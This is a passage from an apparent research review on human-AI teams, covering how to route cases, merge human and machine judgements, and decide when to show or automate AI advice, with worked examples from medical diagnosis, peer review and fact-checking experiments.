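Their method starts with a large set of candidate routers. For each training item, it picks an expert at random, and it is more likely to ask that expert when the remaining candidates disagree more about sending them the item. It then drops candidates that are clearly worse than the best one. Answers that were less likely to be collected get more weight, to correct for the uneven sampling.

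On ten datasets, this approach was about as accurate as the standard method. It used less than 40% as many expert answers on datasets with two experts, and less than 30% on those with more. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per item, which limits the share to 50% with two experts, 33% with three and 4% with 26. Choosing when to ask seems to add a smaller reduction.

DeSalvo and colleagues also prove that if one of the candidate routers is perfect, the number of answers needed grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of training items. If none is perfect, the bound grows in proportion to the number of items, although it can still be much lower than the standard method's. The proof assumes that for every item at least one expert is right, but in the running example the human and the machine are both wrong on 5 of the 100 items. The experts in the tests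 were again simulated, each perfect on a single category. The training items already had reference labels, which can take even more expert time to produce.

### Asking a person about part of a case

A person can judge just part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide a case into several aspects, have an AI model score all of them, and ask a human to score only a few. A statistical model then predicts the final decision from both sets of scores.

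An aspect is worth asking about if it matters to the decision and the AI model's scores leave much of the human's score unexplained. In the linear version of their method, the value of asking about a single aspect is:

(weight of the aspect in the decision)² × (variance in the human's score that the AI scores don't explain)

Suppose novelty has a weight of 2 and an unexplained variance of 0.01, while clarity has a weight of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 0.09. The value of asking the human, which is the squared weight times the unexplained variance, is 0.04 for novelty and 0.0225 for clarity. The human should therefore judge novelty, even though the AI model is worse at predicting the human's view of clarity.

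Tan and colleagues tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided each review into ten aspects and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave the paper. When they asked GPT-5-mini (2025) for this score directly, it was off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model based on GPT-5-mini's scores for the ten aspects was off by about 0.7 points, and adding one well-chosen human score reduced the error to below 0.55 points.

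When combined with scores from GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1 (2025), two or three human scores were enough to predict as well as all ten human scores alone. With Google's less accurate Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025), it took four or five. The aspects selected most often were the rigour of the evidence and the originality of the work. Predictions were worse when reviewers were asked about the aspects where they and the AI model were expected to disagree most. They were also worse when the aspects varied from paper to paper, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn which questions suited which paper.

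Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human scores for single aspects from finished reviews, so no reviewer answered questions about single aspects. The overall score they predicted came from the same reviewers, and a reviewer's opinion of a paper's rigour helps to predict that reviewer's overall score whether or not either is right. The reviewers had also reviewed the whole paper. A reviewer asked only about rigour and originality would still have to read most of it, so using 20–30% of the human scores could save much less than 70% of the reviewer's time.

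## Merging two judgements of the same item

A router chooses between the human and the machine before the human has looked at the item. A rule that merges their separate judgements can also use what the human found. Suppose a machine is right on 80% of a certain kind of X-ray. For half of these patients, the medical history settles the diagnosis and the radiologist is always right. For the other half, the radiologist guesses and is right half the time. The radiologist is therefore 75% accurate on this kind overall, so a router that uses only the X-ray gives every case to the machine, and the team gets 80% right. If the radiologist instead reads every X-ray and says when the history is decisive, the team can follow the radiologist in those cases and the machine in the rest. The team then gets 90% right, provided the machine is equally accurate in both halves.

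*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a router without the human's extra information generally does worse than one that has it. The two do equally well only if the extra information never changes who is the better choice. But the radiologist in the example has to read every X-ray, while the router without that information would have sent the radiologist none.

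### Adding log-odds

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks, and the human then gives it a probability of 0.7 and the machine 0.8, both calibrated. The human's odds are 7 to 3, so evidence like the human's is 7/3 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. The machine's evidence is 4 times as common. If the two pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, they occur together 7/3 × 4 ≈ 9.3 times as often in patients with pneumonia. The combined odds are then 9.3 to 1, a probability of about 0.90.

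Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the general rule is:

merged log-odds = human's log-odds + machine's log-odds − log-odds before any evidence

The last term is zero when both answers start out equally likely. Otherwise it avoids counting how common the disease is twice, since each party's probability already reflects that. If only 20% of patients have pneumonia, the same two judgements merge to 0.97, because it takes stronger evidence to raise a probability to 0.7 from 0.2 than from 0.5.

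Now suppose the human and the machine look at the same X-ray, and the machine picks up everything the human notices and more. Of 100 X-rays to which the machine gives a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, 80 show it, whatever the human thinks. The correct probability therefore stays at 0.80, but the rule still gives 0.90 because it counts the shared evidence twice.

Double counting can also reverse a decision. If the machine gives 0.6 and the human 0.3, the right answer is still the machine's 0.6, but the rule gives 0.39 and the team wrongly sends the patient home. Most real pairs share some evidence, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between the two parties before merging their scores.

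### A bare label and a set of probabilities

People often give an answer without a probability, and those who do give one are often badly calibrated. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, therefore ask the human only for a label. From past answers they estimate the human's confusion matrix, a table of how often the human gives each label to items of each true category. They also calibrate the machine's probabilities. Each category then gets a score:

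score = machine's probability for the category × how often the human gives this label to items in that category

Dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities. In the pneumonia example, the human flags 80% of X-rays that show pneumonia and 20% of those that don't. If the machine gives pneumonia a 30% chance and the human flags the X-ray, the scores are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for pneumonia and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for no pneumonia. The merged probability of pneumonia is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%.

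Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10H and the distorted images that Steyvers and colleagues also used. These were the error rates with two of their classifiers:

| Images | Classifier | Human | Classifier alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 (2016) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted images | VGG-19 (2014) | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

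As few as ten labelled images were enough for the combination to beat both the human and the classifier. The method needs so few because it initially assumes that the human is as accurate as the classifier was in training, and because calibrating the classifier requires estimating only one number. Merging only the two labels, without the classifier's probabilities, did not produce a useful combination on CIFAR-10H. Both classifiers are now very old, so these gains are little evidence of what a person could add to a current model.

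On yes-or-no questions, merging the machine's probability with a human's label, without a confidence rating, can't improve on good routing. For any machine probability, the human's label either decides the merged answer or makes no difference. For example, if the human is 80% accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, their label decides the merged answer whenever the machine is less than 80% confident. Chow's rule with the same threshold sends only those items to the human and gives identical answers. Merging can get more answers right than such a router only if the human also reports their confidence or the questions have more than two possible answers.

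The rule also assumes that the human and the machine have independent evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if a machine already gives the best possible probabilities for an image, merging them with an informative label from a human who saw only the same image makes the probabilities worse, because the shared evidence is counted twice. They varied VGG-19's confidence without changing its answers, then merged its predictions with real human labels for the distorted images. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictions. The best-calibrated classifier did give the best result in a test on skin lesions, where the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier used only the image. A team can avoid the double counting by learning the merging rule from both parties' answers to the same items, although this takes more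 labelled data.

### A second person for disagreements

In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the rule needs no probabilities and no past data. A human and a machine judge each item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human, who also works without seeing the machine's answer, breaks the tie. If every human is right with probability *h*, whatever the others answered:

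- accuracy = share of items that the first human and the machine both get right + *h* × share on which they disagree
- human judgements per item = 1 + share on which they disagree

In the running example, the first human and the machine agree on 75 of the 100 yes-or-no items and get 70 of those right. A second human judges the 25 items on which they disagree. If the second human gets 80% of those right, the team gets 70 + 20 = 90 items right. This takes 125 human judgements, 100 from the first human and 25 from the second.

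The tree overrules the machine only when both humans disagree with it. If each human is 80% accurate on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree (0.64 / 0.68). Overruling the machine then improves accuracy on average, as long as the machine is less than 94% accurate and its errors are independent of theirs.

But two people tend to make the same mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, reports that participants without AI help were 67.8% accurate on their own and 70.5% when they voted in committees. With independent errors, the committees would have reached 75.6%, so shared errors removed about two thirds of the possible gain. The second human in the running example may also find the 25 disputed items harder than the rest.

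A second paper by the same group, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), measured how accurately a second human judged disputed items in ten datasets. The second human sided with the machine 71% of the time when it was right, but against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The table applies these rates, and some simpler assumptions, to the running example.

| Second human's judgements of the 25 disputed items | Team's right answers |
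|---|---|
| Always the same as the first human's | 80 |
| Right at the rates measured in the ten datasets | 85.4 |
| Right on 80% | 90 |
| Always right | 95 |

With the measured rates, the tree does barely better than the machine's 85, despite the 125 human judgements.

### Tests of the tree

Berger and colleagues first compared the tree with a majority vote of three people, using six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The tree was more accurate in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, so it never achieved complementarity. In five of the six, people's answers were more similar to each other than to the machine's. The only large language model among the machines was Anthropic's June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

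The team can partly control which kind of error it makes by changing the machine's threshold for a yes. If the machine always outputs yes, the final answer is yes when either human says yes, and if it always outputs no, both humans have to say yes. Thresholds in between balance misses and false alarms less extremely, and in every dataset at least one of them produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the three-person vote.

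*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with advising, using ten datasets that contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the difference could be due to chance. It was about 10 points more accurate than advised people when the machine was right and about 12 points less accurate when the machine was wrong. Because the machines were right 77% of the time, the tree was more accurate overall. It was less accurate in a few comparisons where the advice came with explanations or a statement of the machine's accuracy. The task in those comparisons was to spot fake hotel reviews, which people did correctly only 51% of the time without help, so they made poor tie-breakers.

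The comparison gives the tree an advantage, because it used 1.20 to 1.49 people per item while advising used one. An employer could spend that extra time on advising instead, by having two advised people judge the doubtful items. Extra judgements help most when they come from the most accurate people. When Berger and colleagues chose tie-breakers from the most accurate third, the tree beat advising by 6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read everything and ask a senior doctor only about the disagreements.

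### Ranked diagnoses from physicians and language models

Many questions have thousands of possible answers instead of two. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 (all 2023), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large (both 2024). The reference label was the case author's diagnosis, which a panel of medical editors had approved.

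To merge the lists, Zöller and colleagues first matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as the same answer. A diagnosis in place *r* on a list earned 1/*r* points, multiplied by a weight for whoever wrote the list. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, while all physicians shared a single weight. For example, a physician with a weight of 1 might list tuberculosis and then sarcoidosis, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists lymphoma and then tuberculosis. Tuberculosis gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, lymphoma 1.2 and sarcoidosis 0.5, so tuberculosis comes first in the merged list.

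Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models together beat 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still improved the results of each model and of all five together. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The physicians and models often failed on different cases. When a model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, an individual physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. When a physician and a model both failed, they tended to choose different wrong diagnoses, whereas models more often agreed on the same wrong one. This difference helps a merging rule because points for the correct diagnosis add up while points for wrong ones are spread across several diagnoses. Wrong answers can't spread out this way on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong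 answer.

The most accurate model left out the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases and the average physician in 49%. The reported shares imply that both left it out in about 24% of cases, more than the 17% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.31. In about 10% of cases, the physician included the correct diagnosis and the model did not.

All five models are well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer ones. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so the gain would probably be smaller with current models. Shi and colleagues found that people could still correct many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors in 2026, but the questions were about AI safety, not medicine. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in real clinics, because the platform's editors may have left out many of the simple cases that doctors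 see every day.

### When merging is worth the time

In the running example, the ideal router that could recognise X-rays with an implant got 89 right with 20 human readings. The tree gets 90 right with 125 readings if the second human is 80% accurate on disputed items, so it takes 105 extra readings to avoid one more error. If each one-minute reading costs $0.50, then by this rough estimate the tree is the better choice only if an error costs more than $52.50.

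If the router can't identify which X-rays the human reads better, its best option is to leave them all to the machine, which gets 85 right. The tree then makes 5 fewer errors using 125 readings, at $12.50 per error avoided. But with second humans like those in the ten datasets, it avoids only about a third of an error, at nearly $180 per error.

Merging is most likely to be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences and the human has information that neither the machine nor the router has. A team can reduce the human work by asking for a human judgement only when some plausible answer would change the result. For example, if the machine is 99% confident and the human is never more than 90% reliable, the log-odds rule will give the machine's answer whatever the human says.

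The calculation is different where people already judge every item more than once, as in the double reading of mammograms. Three people who are each 80% accurate and make independent errors need 232 judgements to decide 100 items by majority vote, if the third judges only the items on which the first two disagree. Replacing one of the first two with the machine in the running example reduces this to 125 human judgements, so the tree can save human time even if it adds nothing to the machine's accuracy.

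## Showing people the machine's answer, and when to withhold or automate it

Most experiments on human-AI teams test advising rather than routing or combining. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of their two members.

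### How advised people compare with the better member

The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference by the standard deviation of the results (Hedges' *g*). The teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than their better member, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39 lower. They beat the human by 0.46 when the human was the stronger member, but scored 0.54 lower than the AI when the AI was stronger.

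They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Advised human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. That may be true, but part of the pattern comes from how accurate people were relative to the machine before they got advice. The advice raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and by only 9 on the birds. People judging reviews remained below the machine because they had started 18 points behind it, while any improvement on the birds counted as complementarity because people had started ahead.

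The negative average is evidence about advising but almost none about routing, because only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Teams in those 3 experiments were 0.22 above their better member, with a confidence interval from 0.42 below to 0.87 above. In addition, about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. On the few tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, teams were 0.19 above their better member, though this could be due to chance.

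Most of the machines were older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. This might suggest that teams were improving, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, doesn't support that. It used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract the results. Teams, including people advised by AI, were 0.53 above people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, teams were 0.35 below their better member, or 0.20 below without the outliers. Teams that divided the work did better than other teams, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so future experiments would need to confirm this.

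Few of the earlier experiments gave people a chance to learn how good the machine was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they worked. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks and no practice. Teams were 0.17 below their better member without feedback and 0.12 above it with feedback, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

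Feedback seemed to matter most when the machine also explained its answers. Teams with explanations but no feedback were 0.31 below the better member, while teams with both were 0.30 above it, with an interval from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. This may be because people can't tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one until they see which answers were right. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the results.

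### Neglect, double counting and lost effort

A person who sees the machine's answer has to combine it with their own evidence in their head, whereas the log-odds rule uses a formula. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before any evidence is considered. The machine puts the probability at 80%, and the radiologist's own evidence alone would suggest 30%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the rule gives 63%, so the radiologist should diagnose pneumonia.

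Automation neglect means giving the machine's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. If the radiologist gives the machine's log-odds only half their proper weight, the combined probability falls to 46% and the patient goes home. Overconfidence can produce the same decision. A radiologist who gives the machine full weight but doubles the weight of their own evidence arrives at 42%. Someone who sees only the final decision can't tell which mistake the radiologist made, but the remedies differ. A radiologist who neglects the machine needs to learn how good it is, while an overconfident one needs to learn the limits of their own judgement.

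Correlation neglect means treating the machine's answer as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the person has already seen. The person then counts the shared evidence twice, as the log-odds rule does. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made both errors at once.

Effort crowd-out is the drop in people's effort when they see a confident machine answer. It can be useful, because a radiologist who spends less time on X-rays the machine gets right has more time for others. But it does harm if the radiologist would have caught the machine's mistake by looking properly, and the radiologist's opinion then adds little to the machine's.

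### When the machine repeats what the person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the value of a second opinion depends on whether it rests on the same evidence as the first. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one opinion is available and it is positive, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both are positive and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83%. But if the AI system reacts to exactly what the doctor noticed, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who neglects the correlation would treat a patient who is probably healthy.

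Their model shows how much overlap an advised person can tolerate. The truth is a normally distributed quantity, and there is a large pool of equally informative but noisy cues about it. The human's estimate is an average of some of these cues and the machine's is an average of others. The overlap is the share of the machine's cues that the human already has. The person knows how precise each estimate is but assumes that they are independent, so the shared cues count twice. The expected squared error of the advised person is then:

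1/*T* + 2 × overlap × *M* / *T*², where *T* = *P* + *H* + *M*

*H* and *M* are the precisions of the human's and the machine's estimates, and each is proportional to the number of cues behind the estimate. *P* is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The first term is the error the person would have if there were no overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds. The human alone has an expected error of 1/(*P* + *H*), and the machine alone 1/(*P* + *M*).

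Suppose *P* and *H* are both 1, the machine has half as many cues as the human, and the human already has 70% of the machine's cues. The advice then raises the human's error from 0.500 to 0.512. Someone who allowed for the overlap could have used the same advice to reduce the error to 0.486.

By comparing the formulas for the human with and without advice, Amin and colleagues find that advice helps only if:

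*M* > (*P* + *H*) × (2 × overlap − 1)

If the human has less than half of the machine's cues, the right side is negative and even a weak machine helps. With more overlap, the machine has to be good enough to make up for the double counting. But if it is too good, it does better alone, because the human dilutes its estimate. The table gives the range in which the advised person beats both the unaided human and the machine alone, again with *P* equal to *H*.

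| Machine's cues that the human already has | Machine's cues as a multiple of the human's |
|---|---|
| 25% | Up to 2.56 |
| 50% | Up to 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | No such range |

At 70% overlap, if the machine has less than 0.80 times as many cues as the human, the human should decide without seeing its answer. If it has more than 1.06 times as many, the machine should decide alone. At 75% overlap or more, showing the human the machine's answer is never the best arrangement, and whichever of the two is more accurate should decide alone.

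Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap in a given field stays about the same as AI improves, because a better machine collects familiar and unfamiliar cues in the same proportions. They conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable unless people get better at using advice. But in their model, the machine can't collect cues it has no access to. If half of the human's cues are out of its reach and the overlap is 25%, the machine can never have more than twice as many cues as the human. It would need 2.56 times as many to do better alone, so the human should stay involved however good the machine becomes. The overlap could also change if the machine gained a new source of information, such as web search. Amin and colleagues haven't tested the model on real people, who may notice some of the overlap and have other biases.

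### A rule for when to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) measures how accurate people are after all their biases have had their effect, without having to identify which biases they have.

Suppose people judge whether statements are true, and a calibrated machine gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. *V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see *x*. A machine that decides alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). This is 90% if *x* is 0.9, 80% if *x* is 0.2, and 50% if *x* is 0.5. The team's accuracy is an average over all statements, so the team does best by choosing the more accurate option at each value of *x*:

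- If max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*), the machine decides.
- Otherwise, a person sees *x* and decides.

If people are only 85% accurate when the machine shows them a probability of 90%, the machine should decide, whether they lose the 5 points through neglect, double counting or lack of effort. Someone who used the advice perfectly would do at least as well as the machine, because they could always copy it, so in this framework automation improves accuracy only because people use advice imperfectly. The rule doesn't count the human time saved, which would be another reason to automate.

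*V* can also show when to withhold information from the person. Suppose people are 70% accurate when they see a probability of 50%, but only 66% accurate when they see 35% or 65%, because they are less careful. The machine alone would be 65% accurate on those statements. If 35% and 65% are equally common, half of the statements are true, so the interface could truthfully display 50% for all of them. People would then work harder and get 70% right. Replacing probabilities with their average can help only if *V* is higher at that average than the average of *V* over the original probabilities. This is never the case if *V* is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, so the machine should then disclose its exact probability for every statement it doesn't decide itself.

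The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, not on its wording or on the mix of statements behind it. Overlapping information can break this assumption. Suppose the person and the machine have exactly the same information. If the machine displays 50% because that information gives no clue to the answer, the person can only guess and is right half the time. But if it displays 50% for a mixture of true and false statements that the information is enough to tell apart, the person gets them all right. *V*(0.5) would then have to be both 50% and 100%.

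### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 adults in the United States judge 30 statements each. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled as true or false. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), without web access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants saw the calibrated probability, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

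The advised participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%. These nearly equal averages hide large differences:

| GPT-4o's probability of true | Advised person | GPT-4o alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | Machine |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | Machine |

People were more accurate than GPT-4o when GPT-4o's probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and less accurate outside that range. *V* was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate decisions outside the range and show people the exact probability inside it. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that this policy would be 75.1% accurate.

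They predicted almost the same accuracy, 74.8%, if people got no advice on the individual statements they judged. In this version the machine decides slightly more statements, leaving people those with a probability of being true between about 40% and 67%. People learn only that 57% of these statements are true. *V* is almost flat in this range, so knowing whether a statement's probability is 45% or 65% hardly improves their answers.

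A second stage in September 2024 tested these predictions on 2,000 new participants. Agarwal and colleagues had filed an amended plan for it on 30 August in the registry entry *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. The human time in the table is an average over all statements, including those the machine decided.

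| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides if confident, person sees exact probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Machine decides if confident, person gets no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Person decides everything, sees exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides everything, sees one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
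| Person decides everything, gets no advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The 73.5% accuracy was measured in the first stage, so it isn't strictly a prediction. The other four predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted. This is probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also slightly easier for people, so the assumption behind *V* wasn't exactly true.

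The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points and advice on every statement by 2.6 points. Showing people the probability on the statements they judged added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, and took them four more seconds per statement. An employer would therefore do well to withhold the advice. Even then, people would spend about 27 minutes on every 100 statements to prevent 1.4 of the machine's errors.

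The choice is different if the law or public opinion requires a person to make every decision. In that case, showing people the machine's advice raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no advice. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked as well as the exact probability.

Unlike people's unaided answers, *V* accounts for how people respond to a different mix of items. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a policy in which the machine decides only the statements it rates more than 58% likely to be true. People's unaided answers suggest they would get 61.2% of the remaining statements right. *V* predicts 65.3%, because people who know that fewer of the remaining statements are true will answer "true" less often. The experiment didn't include this policy.

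### Why people didn't make better use of the advice

The participants saw the correct answer after every statement, including five practice statements, but still did worse than GPT-4o when it was confident. Feedback over a few dozen statements was not enough to get them to use advice well, whatever role it played in the studies that Berger and colleagues examined.

Using a simple log-odds model, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants gave GPT-4o's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, when the ideal weights would be about 1 each. The main problem was therefore overconfidence in their own evidence, and automation neglect was a minor one. Perfect use of both sources would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting the overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting the neglect alone by 0.1. Statements that participants reported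 as definitely true were false 16% of the time, and those they reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time.

These estimates were not part of the registered plan and assume everyone combines evidence the same way. The radiologists in the earlier experiment seemed to have the opposite problem, neglecting the AI without being overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

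People also worked less when they saw a confident answer. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Some of this difference might arise because confident answers go with easier statements. A comparison with participants who saw no probability avoids this problem:

| GPT-4o's probability of true | Change in time spent because of the advice | Change in accuracy of the person's own evidence |
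|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 second | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |

The last column estimates how often people would be right if they relied only on what they had found out themselves. The only clear loss was on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false, which were rare. Over all statements, the loss was about 0.1 points, so effort crowd-out reduced accuracy very little here. The effect can be much stronger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment with recruiters in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40% and led to worse decisions.

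A designer could respond to people's reluctance to follow the machine by exaggerating its confidence. In the fact-checking data, a designer who assumed that people would take the displayed probabilities at face value would show every probability of 75% or more as 100% and every probability of 32% or less as 0%. The designer would expect an accuracy of 74.7%. But once people learned what the displayed numbers really meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from honest advice, because the exaggeration removes information without helping people use it better.

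Merging the two judgements by formula wouldn't have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to combine GPT-4o's probability with the probability that the advised person reported. The model was 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the best division of work, but it needed a human judgement of every statement.

### What changes with a newer model

GPT-4o is now an old model. To estimate what a newer one would change, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, assess 5,000 of the statements with web search. They replaced only GPT-4o's probabilities with the new model's and kept *V* at its 2024 measurement, without running a new experiment with people.

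| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the machine alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Predicted accuracy if people decide everything with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of statements that people should decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Predicted gain of the best policy over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People should still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this adds almost nothing to accuracy. Most of these statements have probabilities close to 0.33 or 0.69, where an advised person is barely more accurate than the machine. Asking people to decide every statement would now be a mistake, because they would be 3.4 points less accurate than the machine.

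Even the gain of 0.4 points may be too high, because *V* may have changed. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, often because they searched the web and GPT-4o couldn't. When GPT-5.6 Sol is unsure after its own web search, a person who runs a similar search will probably be unsure too. On the other hand, people may have become better at using AI advice since 2024, so only a new experiment could show whether 0.4 points is too high.

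The reference labels also limit what the comparison can show. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that had been marked wrong and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that share holds for all of its apparent errors, the model was wrong on about 5% of the statements, not 13.6%, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. An earlier check of 50 random statements had found three wrong labels and three statements that nobody could settle from the evidence.

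Faulty labels also inflate the share of statements that the rule sends to people, because Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the model's probabilities against the same labels. If GPT-5.6 Sol correctly calls a group of statements true but a third of them have the wrong label, its calibrated probability for the group drops to 67%, and the rule sends them to people.

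## Chest X-rays: an experiment on who should read which case

The fact-checkers were amateurs with a few cents at stake, and professionals may use advice differently. Agarwal and colleagues tested working radiologists on chest X-rays, then calculated which X-rays the AI should decide, which a radiologist should read alone, and which a radiologist should read while seeing the AI's prediction. The latest revision of their paper is from August 2026, but they released the first version in 2023, so the readings are at least three years old.

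### Four versions of the same task

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They judged past patients' X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which affects the heart or the area between the lungs. The reference label was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

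One group of 159 radiologists read 60 X-rays each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, all staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, read each of 60 X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 X-rays without CheXpert's predictions and then again with them. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes with the prediction.

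Before they started, the radiologists saw figures on CheXpert's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They agreed with the specialists about as often as the patients' original radiologists at Stanford did, so they probably took the task as seriously as their normal work.

### What the predictions and the history changed

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the chance of giving a higher probability to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. CheXpert scored 0.85, and a formula that combined its probability with a radiologist's scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

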